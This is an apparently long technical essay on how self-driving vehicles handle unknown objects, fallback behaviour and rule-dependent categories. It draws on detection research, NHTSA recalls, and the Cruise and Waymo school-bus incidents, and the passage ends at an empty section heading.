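A planner that receives only the label "unknown" can't distinguish a deer from a concrete barrier, although it should wait for the deer and steer around the barrier. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) presents BOUND, a detector that gives unknown objects a broader label, such as "animal". It uses a tree of classes, much like the hierarchical taxonomies for known road users. If BOUND reports a broad class but none of the specific classes beneath it, the object counts as an unknown member of that broad class.

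BOUND differs from an ordinary detector in how it trains. All the boxes in an image share a fixed total of objectness, and most of them get exactly zero. Training raises the scores of labelled objects. Unlike the usual method, it doesn't lower the score of every unlabelled object individually. If an unlabelled box scores well on a broad class, training treats it as a possible unknown object instead of background.

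The classifier also links each specific class $c$ to its parent $p(c)$:

$$\tilde{y}_c = y_c \cdot \big(y_{p(c)}\big)^{\alpha_c}$$

Here $y$ is a class's own score, and training sets the strength $\alpha_c$ of the link to its parent class. Suppose "penguin" scores 0.9 and "bird" only 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ the combined penguin score is 0.45, but with $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 0.78. A weak link works better here because penguins don't look much like other birds.

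On a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, BOUND found 20.9, 20.6 and 22.0 per cent of the unknown objects in three successive tasks. PROB, the best of the earlier methods, found 19.4, 17.4 and 19.6 per cent. BOUND put 29.9, 15.3 and 28.6 per cent of the unknown objects it found under the correct parent category. In the first task, it therefore both found and correctly grouped about 6 per cent of all unknown objects.

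How well the grouping works depends heavily on which classes the researchers withhold. In a second version of the benchmark, all the animals belong to the same task, so the detector has been trained on either all of them or none. Correct grouping fell to 4 or 5 per cent. In a third test, the team withheld a random third of about 1,200 classes, so most unknown objects had known relatives. BOUND grouped 79.5 per cent of them correctly with a shallow tree and 38.1 per cent with a deeper one.

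A vehicle trained on dogs, horses and cows could therefore probably recognise a deer as an animal, but it would do much worse if its training had included no animals. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that image-based methods learn what an object looks like mainly from the known classes, so they tend to miss the unknown objects that least resemble those classes.

The tree comes from WordNet, a dictionary database that sorts words by meaning. For driving, it would be better to sort objects by how the vehicle should respond to them, since a dead deer and a live one are both animals but only the live one can run. Some mistakes are also more dangerous than others. A vehicle that mistakes a barrier for an animal waits needlessly, while one that mistakes an animal for debris may pass too close to something about to move.

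### Checking only whether space is filled

Geometric methods avoid the question of class. They estimate which parts of space are filled and how the filled parts move.

The oldest approach is lidar clustering. The software first estimates the road surface and removes the points that lie on it. It then joins remaining points that are close together, for instance within half a metre, and draws a box around each group. It can estimate the groups' speed by tracking them. A sofa and a car go through the same steps. The weak point is the removal of the road. Nekrasov and colleagues note that the methods for this are sensitive to their settings and lose many smaller objects. If the software discards everything within 10 centimetres of the estimated surface, it also discards a plank lying flat on the road.

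Free-space methods also use what a measurement shows about empty space. A laser pulse that returns from 30 metres away shows that the line up to that point was clear, but gives no information about what lies behind it. The software can therefore divide the surroundings into free, occupied and unobserved space, and the planner can restrict the vehicle to free space. The vehicle then moves only where there is evidence that the way is clear, instead of stopping only when a detector finds an obstacle.

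An occupancy grid combines such measurements over time. It divides space into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores the odds that each cell is filled. Each new measurement multiplies those odds, by the same method that can steady a class label. In an invented example, a pulse that ends in a cell multiplies its odds by 4, and a pulse that passes through halves them. After three hits, a cell that started at even odds is 64 times as likely to be filled as empty. An occupancy network is a neural network that learns to estimate such a grid from sensor data, often including cells that the sensors can't see and a speed for each filled cell. It doesn't need class names, but it can still do badly on shapes that its training data lacked.

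Researchers at Uber's self-driving division combined geometry with open-set detection and published the result 19 months after the Tempe crash. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, open with a driver who changes lanes to avoid a small dark animal and learns only afterwards that it was a raccoon. Their network takes an occupancy grid made from lidar points and gives each point $i$ a position $x_i$ and a learned list of numbers $\phi_i$, trained to be similar for points on the same object. The software first assigns points to known objects and to the road where the match is good enough. It then clusters the leftover points into unknown objects, using a distance that mixes position and learned similarity:

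$$d_{ij}^2 = \beta\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + (1-\beta)\,\|\phi_i - \phi_j\|^2$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary clustering by position. The learned part helps to separate objects that stand close together.

The training data had only four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. For testing, the team outlined 10,127 other objects as unknowns. The method scored 66.0 out of 100 for finding and outlining unknown objects, against 62.7 for the best alternative. On a separate set of rare scenes, it scored 62.5 against 57.9.

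These scores are much higher than the recall figures for photographs, but the training data made the task easier. Its leftover points already included unlabelled examples of the kinds of object that later served as unknowns. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, methods of this type do poorly in image tests on objects entirely absent from training.

### Benchmarks built from chosen unknowns

Nekrasov and colleagues created the STU dataset to test lidar methods on new objects. They compared the labels of two existing driving datasets, picked objects that appear in neither, and placed them on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic. The objects range from very small items to a chair and a surfboard. Of the 70 sequences with such objects, 68 are staged, and only two show objects the team came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway.

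Simple methods perform poorly. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reprints the scores of a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement signals an unknown object. The ensemble scores a random point on an unknown object higher than a random ordinary point 91 per cent of the time. But to catch 95 per cent of the points on unknown objects, it must also flag 37 per cent of the ordinary points, which are far more numerous. In a scan with 100,000 ordinary points and 50 on a fallen bucket, it would raise about 37,000 false alarms to find 48 of the bucket's points. Its average precision was only 6.9 out of 100.

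STU also leaves out the hardest cases, scoring only objects within 50 metres that return more than five lidar points. A vehicle can easily stop within that distance from 30 mph, but from 65 mph it needs about 60 metres even when braking at 7 metres per second squared. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover debris at the distance where a vehicle on a highway would have to react.

Other tests reuse existing classes as their unknowns. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses STU and an older dataset, SemanticKITTI, in which it treats the classes "other-structure" and "other-object" as unknown. Those classes contain ordinary roadside things that annotators chose not to name individually, so they are a weak substitute for unexpected objects.

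NAN-SPOT's threshold between known and unknown objects also depends on which unknowns were chosen. Zhang and colleagues trained the module on images with labelled unknown objects and set the threshold using more images from the same collection. That threshold was nearly the best one on their larger test set, which is somewhat reassuring. But that set also consists of everyday photographs, and a threshold that suits toys and kitchen tools may not suit a ladder on a motorway at night.

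### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

A chain across a car park entrance is a good test of the claim that geometry alone is enough. The chain's class doesn't matter if the software can detect that something fills the space ahead.

On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 reports, 17 of them crashes, and mentions gates and chains among the objects the vehicles hit. Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) raised the total to 31 incidents. The agency wrote that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". For each incident, it asked Waymo for video alongside the vehicle's planned path and its predictions for other road users, and a short explanation of the decisions that led to the incident.

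In a second letter in June, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how Waymo detects and classifies gated property, and how it handles barriers moved after it has mapped an area. NHTSA also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020. It counted gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, so classifying them depends on both rules and shape.

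Waymo filed a recall of 1,212 systems in May 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) refers to 16 collisions with chains or gates, none of which hurt anyone. NHTSA had identified seven, which happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo had already released new software on 7 November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. The company reported that the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported in July that NHTSA had closed its investigation without further action, citing this recall and an earlier one over a utility pole.

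In the recall report, Waymo attributed the vehicles' collisions either to how the ADS detected the barriers or to how it responded after detecting them, and gave no more specific cause.

Simple geometry suggests why a chain is hard to detect. In an idealised example with invented sensor settings, not Waymo's, a lidar's rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart. At 20 metres, the rows are 7 centimetres apart, so a level chain one centimetre thick will fall between two of them about six times out of seven. At 5 metres, the rows are under 2 centimetres apart and will often hit the chain.

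An occupancy grid can then lose the chain again. About eleven rows cross a 20-centimetre cell at 5 metres. If one hits the chain and ten pass above or below it, the update rule from the earlier example multiplies the cell's odds by $4 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.004. The grid marks the cell as almost certainly empty, although the lidar has measured the chain. The designer can give hits much more weight than passes, but then raindrops, dust and exhaust fumes also cause cells to be marked as occupied.

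In Tempe in November 2023, a Waymo car touched a hanging chain at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* pages, which reproduce the filings that companies send to NHTSA. The pages give a speed of 4 mph for a similar case in Santa Monica the following April. Even at 8 mph, a car can stop in about 2 metres with moderate braking, so distance probably wasn't the main difficulty. Either the software failed to detect the chain at very close range, or it detected something and discounted it.

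Collisions continued after the software update. Platform Aeronaut includes a filing about a Waymo vehicle that hit a hanging chain in an Austin car park at 8 mph in September 2025, and at least five more from April to June of that year, in Tempe, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, so five in three months is roughly one per five million miles. This rate is hard to compare with the years before the update because the fleet had grown. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, also notes that NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting crashes on 16 June 2025, so later filings may leave out light contacts.

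These collisions are evidence against relying on geometry alone, but the evidence would be stronger if Waymo had shown that its sensors missed the chains. A learned class for chains and gates could help, because a camera can capture the posts on either side and the sign hanging in the middle. Software that recognises the posts and sign can infer a barrier between the posts even where the lidar returns only a few scattered points.

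### What an occupied cell leaves out

Even a perfect occupancy grid would omit much of what a driver needs to know. It records what fills space now and estimates movement only for objects already moving. A child standing at the kerb and a postbox beside her can fill similar cells, though only the child might step into the road. In one collision on Platform Aeronaut, an automatic barrier arm at a car park exit opened, the Waymo vehicle started forward, and the arm closed again in front of it. The space had been free, but someone who recognises a barrier arm knows that it may come down.

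A grid also does not show whether an object is soft. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than 200 dashcam videos of unusual hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags blowing across the road and smoke. A bag and a boar can fill about the same number of cells, but only the boar justifies hard braking. The benchmark also records how the human driver reacted in each video, giving researchers some evidence of which objects mattered.

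Replacing classes with a direct judgement of danger is difficult. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, trained a detector in simulation to label every object as harmful or harmless. An object counts as harmful if it overlaps a zone about one lane wide in front of the vehicle. The zone's length in metres is twice the vehicle's speed in metres per second, plus a fixed minimum distance. The detector coped fairly well with 11 kinds of object it had never seen, such as a hay bale and a mailbox. Its average precision on the harmful ones was 0.65 out of 1.

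The definition of harm is the weak part, as Taha and colleagues partly concede by calling it a simplified first step. Under this rule, a hay bale and an empty shopping bag in the lane are both harmful. A pedestrian just outside the zone is harmless until they step into it. Uber's software treated "other" objects in much the same way.

Geometric checks are still worth having as a layer beneath classification because they can detect a sofa that every classifier has missed. BOUND's coarse labels could then help the planner judge whether the object might move. Deciding how hard the vehicle should brake when it has only the geometry is part of designing its fallback.

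Some hazards don't fill the space above the road. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall because on faster roads its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives loss of control as the risk. The software could detect the water, but an occupancy grid alone could show the same lane as free space.

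## Fallback behaviour: what the vehicle does when it is unsure

A vehicle that has detected something it can't identify must still decide what to do within the next tenth of a second, even if it just carries on. Its fallback is what it does when it can't classify or plan with confidence. Uber's one-second pause before braking in Tempe was a kind of fallback, but it relied on a human operator to act. A driverless vehicle has the following options, each of which is dangerous in some situations.

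| Response | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow early | The vehicle needs time to gather more evidence | The vehicle slows but then carries on into the hazard |
| Brake hard | The hazard is real and close | Nothing is there and another car is close behind |
| Steer around | The space alongside is clear | The space alongside is closed or someone is about to enter it |
| Stop in the lane | Traffic is slow and can see the vehicle | The vehicle is just past a bend or on a railway crossing |
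| Pull over | The roadside is clear | Poles or cyclists are there, or a person is under the vehicle |
| Ask a human | The vehicle has already stopped | The answer comes too late or is wrong |
| Avoid the setting | The operator can predict the trouble | The vehicle is already there |

Steering around a hazard can avoid a collision without blocking the road, but it can also take the vehicle into another hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Asking a human takes at least a few seconds, and the human can be mistaken, as a Waymo remote assistant was about a school bus.

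If the trip can't safely continue, the vehicle has to stop somewhere. SAE calls the result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that, despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense. A vehicle parked on a railway crossing would arguably meet the definition.

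Cruise ranked malfunctions in its cars at five levels, each with its own response. A car with a trivial fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to base. With a more serious fault, the car pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as intersections. If it had lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane, wherever it was. Because the scale was based on how much of the car still worked, it was little help when the car was in perfect working order but its software had misinterpreted the scene.

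### When braking is worth the risk of a false alarm

Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that there is a real hazard ahead, meaning something the vehicle ought not to hit. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the extra cost of carrying on if the hazard is real, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the extra cost of braking if it isn't. On average, carrying on costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and braking costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Braking is the better choice when

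$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The examples below are idealised calculations with invented values for harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore brake for an object that is 99.8 per cent likely to be harmless. For objects at the threshold, it would brake needlessly a thousand times for every real hazard. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think that a false alarm is more than a thousandth as bad as a miss.

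They may well be right, because hard braking can itself cause a crash. Suppose a car is following closely, and hard braking carries a 5 per cent chance of a rear-end collision that would do 200 units of harm. That adds 10 units to the expected harm of braking, whether or not the hazard is real. The harm from a false alarm rises from 1 unit to 11, and the extra harm from a miss falls from 1,000 to 990, since braking for a real hazard now also risks a collision. The threshold for braking rises to 11/1,001, or 1.1 per cent. With a heavy lorry close behind at motorway speed, the chance of a collision might be 20 per cent and the harm 500 units, which puts the threshold at about 10 per cent.

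So an object with a 5 per cent chance of being a real hazard justifies hard braking on an empty street but not in front of the lorry. The threshold also rises if braking would come too late to help much, because $C_{\text{miss}}$ includes only the harm that braking can prevent. The planner can account for both factors if it receives the probability, but a fixed threshold inside the classifier can't.

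Very low thresholds are also hard to check. To test whether objects scored at 0.1 per cent are hazards one time in a thousand, a developer needs about 10,000 such objects to expect even ten hazards.

### Why graded responses beat a single threshold

With one threshold, the vehicle either does nothing or brakes hard. Suppose it can also slow gently, which adds no risk of being hit from behind but loses time, counted as 0.2 units of harm. If the hazard is real, slowing gently reduces the expected harm from 1,000 units to 200, because the vehicle can usually still stop once it has better evidence. The table gives the average harm from each response, including lost time, when the car from the earlier example is following closely.

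| Probability of a real hazard | Carry on | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| 1.1% | 11.0 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 200 | 40.2 | 10.8 |

At 1.1 per cent, carrying on and braking hard each have an expected loss of 11 units, so the single-threshold rule favours neither. Slowing gently has less than a quarter of that expected loss. With all three responses available, the vehicle should carry on below about 0.025 per cent, slow gently from there up to about 5.4 per cent, and brake hard above that.

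If the estimates are right, adding an option such as gentle slowing can't raise the lowest expected loss. It also makes the vehicle less sensitive to noise. If the estimate hovers around 1.1 per cent, a vehicle with a single threshold at that value alternates between full braking and none, while one with graded responses keeps slowing. The benefit disappears when there is no time to slow gently, such as when a person steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead.

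### Unexpected braking and the US braking rule

Most of the public evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary cars, because many have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a crash seems imminent. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers said their cars braked suddenly at highway speed while a driver-assistance feature was on. Such complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because many drivers never complain and a few may have overlooked something the car was right to brake for.

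The federal AEB rule of May 2024 is meant to limit both misses and false alarms. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main requirements. A new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

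NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate lying on the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own. Both tests are sensible, since a steel plate gives a strong radar echo and parked cars are common. But a few passes on a test track won't reveal a fault that occurs once in ten thousand miles.

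Carmakers objected to the rule from the start. John Bozzella, who heads their trade association, said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement was titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

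The agency's main stated reason for the delay is that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. But it also asks for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of braking unexpectedly, so it is still collecting the data it needs to set a sensible threshold. Delay also has a downside, since NHTSA had estimated, according to Harris and colleagues, that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

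### The utility pole with a low damage score

To brake for the right things, a vehicle must also estimate how much a collision would matter. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix drove down an alley with wooden utility poles on both sides. The poles stood level with the road surface, with no kerb in front of them, according to The Robot Report. The vehicle hit one at 8 mph as it pulled over, but nobody was hurt.

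Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the vehicle steer clear.

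By the last condition, a wheelie bin next to the pole might have prevented the crash.

The recall report doesn't define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how harmful hitting an object would be, so that the vehicle doesn't swerve for every leaf and plastic bag. If so, the score is a classification that directly controls behaviour. The software had detected something at the pole's position, and an occupancy grid would have marked the space as filled. The vehicle hit the pole anyway because the software assigned a low value to avoiding it.

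In his blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman suspects that the vehicle could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only because it pulled over. He also asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's recall report gives no cause.

Waymo had updated the software and map on all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June. The map update added hard road edges in front of poles and similar permanent objects. It can't help with objects installed later, so the software change probably matters more in the long run.

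### The pull-over with a person under the car

On the evening of Cruise's worst crash, 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light on Market Street in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far crosswalk against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

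Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published the results in a filing to California regulators (Cruise, 2024). The software had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own plan, not with the other path.

After the Nissan hit her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. At 0.25 seconds before impact, the car began to brake and steer because it had detected occupied space ahead. This part of the fallback worked as a geometric check should, because the car reacted to something it could not classify consistently. But the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

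It is disputed whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. That is hard to reconcile with its summary, which concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the impact. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop. He also objects to its earlier acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, which it made because it correctly predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

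The worst decision came after the impact.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel fault and starts to stop the car |
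| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on the type of object and partly on which side of the car the object had hit. For this purpose, it recognised only two types, large objects such as vehicles and small ones such as people, and it treated anything unclassified as a person. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable "pedestrian" label did not affect the car's response.

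After a collision, Cruise's fallback depended on which side of the car had been hit, regardless of whether the software had classified the object as "pedestrian" or "unknown". The software inferred the side from where it had been tracking the object just before contact. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise's rules treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one and called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop on the spot.

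Even then, the car didn't need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. The side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the pull-over. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. It stopped the car because one wheel had turned differently from the others, which it treated as a mechanical fault. If it hadn't stopped then, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

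Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. In this case, human assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. He suspects the car was designed this way partly because of public anger about stranded Cruise cars blocking the streets.

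The braking formula supports waiting. If driving off with someone underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay where it is unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that nobody is there. Cruise's car had reason to doubt that nobody was there, because it had just hit something that, under its own rules, was presumed to be a person.

Exponent was working for Cruise, and large parts of its published report are blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents the company as favourably as possible. That is a good reason to be wary of its claim that the first impact was unavoidable. Its account of the pull-over is easier to believe because it is much less flattering to Cruise. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month.

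### Keeping away from flooded roads

An operator can also keep its vehicles out of places where they would face a difficult decision. Waymo's recall over flooded roads followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, an empty vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit and drove on at a lower speed.

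This graded response failed because the vehicle slowed but still entered deep water. Stopping also has risks on a fast road in heavy rain, when drivers behind may not be able to see far. The best response was probably to stop early or turn off before reaching the water, which would have required detecting it from further away.

That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles drive, in effect narrowing their operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and these restrictions were an interim remedy while the company worked on a permanent one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo narrowed the domain again in November 2026, when it withdrew from freeways because of closed lanes.

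Withdrawal is quick, and it doesn't depend on the vehicle correctly judging the depth of a particular puddle. But Waymo still has to draw a boundary around the roads and hours with an elevated risk of flooding. If the boundary is too wide, people lose their rides on many wet days when the roads are passable, and if it is too narrow, a vehicle can still meet deep water. Withdrawal also works only for hazards that a forecast or a map can reveal in advance. A city robotaxi can't withdraw from pedestrians, and a vehicle that is already on a fast road when a storm breaks still needs a safe way to stop.

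## Categories that depend on traffic law and authority

Membership in a rule-dependent category depends on law or authority as well as appearance. A closed lane can be dry, level and empty, and is closed only because someone with the authority to close it has done so. Deep water on a road, by contrast, is dangerous regardless of the law. Other rule-dependent categories include school buses loading children with their signals on and police officers directing traffic.

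One test of whether a category depends on law or authority is whether its membership could change while everything on the road stayed physically the same. For example, Texas requires oncoming drivers to stop for a loading school bus on an undivided road but not for one on the far side of a divided highway, and lawmakers could change that rule. A pedestrian would still be a pedestrian whatever the legislature decided.

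The distinction isn't absolute, because authorities use flashing lights, cones and uniforms to show drivers which rule applies, and a classifier can learn those markers like any other shape. But one marker can have several meanings. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something quite different from one on a post. A driver who stops at a sign on a post can go when the way is clear, but a driver who stops for a school bus has to wait until its signals are off.

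A vehicle can also break these rules without coming near an object.

| Situation | What the sensors can measure | What the rule requires | A collision-free way to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading school bus | A stopped bus, red lights, an extended stop arm | Stay stopped until the signals are off | Drive past in a clear lane |
| Officer at a junction | A person moving their arms | Follow the signals, even against a traffic light | Pull away into an empty junction |
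| Closed freeway lane | Cones, signs, open road | Stay out | Drive between two cones |
| Police traffic break | A patrol car weaving slowly across the lanes | Stay behind it | Overtake on the shoulder |

The last of these is common in California. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars zigzag across a freeway with their lights on to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead.

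### One bus, two rules

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo vehicle in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing arm, a bar that keeps children from walking close to the front bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month with one incident and no crashes on file, so the suspected defect was a breach of traffic law.

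In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 systems. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes vehicles that were stopped or stopping for a school bus and then drove on before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Nothing in the filing suggests the software failed to recognise the bus or its signals.

Waymo attributes the behaviour to a second rule, that the ADS should avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the ADS could determine that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The same bus could therefore belong to two categories with conflicting rules, since the vehicle had to stay for a loading school bus but move for a priority vehicle.

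This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. In it, Waymo changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the ADS sometimes determined that it was impeding a priority vehicle while it waited at a school bus. The filing doesn't specify the mistaken prediction, such as whether the software expected the bus to pull away, and Waymo left the space for the cause blank.

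With the remedy, the ADS no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo also mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but does not describe them.

A developer who tested only whether the software could recognise school buses and their signals would probably have missed this fault. Exposing it requires a test in which two rules apply to the same object at once. Twenty rules make 190 possible pairs to test, though most pairs never apply to the same object.

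Koopman asked whether the behaviour was old or new, and argued that a new fault would weaken safety claims based on accumulated miles. By Waymo's account, the fault was new and came with the August 2025 release. The company's ADS had passed 100 million miles the month before, and those miles could not have exposed it. They are still some evidence of safety, since most of the software presumably carried over from one release to the next.

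### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another of its vehicles passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, apparently for a different reason. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and may change.

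At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street is undivided, with two lanes each way, a left-turn lane and a 35 mph limit. The bus's red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo traveling east in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

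The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, this one in the right eastbound lane, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently with human drivers, and there was no crash.

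The vehicle at first responded correctly, and better than the drivers around it, by stopping and requesting help before it moved. But the human agent's answer was itself a classification, and the vehicle acted on it. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered no, what the agent could see, or whether the software compared the answer with its own detections.

The prompt also combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the object wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the agent had answered these separately, the software could have compared each answer with what its cameras detected, and a disagreement about something as conspicuous as a school bus would have been a reason to wait.

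How far one answer should count can be worked out with Bayes' rule. The figures here are invented, and the calculation is idealised. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus is active at 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1, and remote agents answer correctly 98 per cent of the time. A "No" then multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.98:

$$9 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18$$

That leaves a 16 per cent chance that children are getting on or off. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the vehicle should move only when the chance is below about 1 per cent. Even if the software had started from 50 per cent, one "No" would lower the chance only to 2 per cent. A second, independent "No" would lower it to well under 1 per cent from either starting point.

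Two agents looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake, so a second opinion helps less than this suggests. A different camera view, or another look ten seconds later, would be more independent. Waiting also causes unusually little delay at a school bus, which normally moves off within a minute or two.

Ranking the rules differently does not protect against a human applying the wrong label. Two days after this incident, a Waymo vehicle passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating both incidents and similar ones in the district, and had not published a probable cause by late 2026.

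### Violations after the fix

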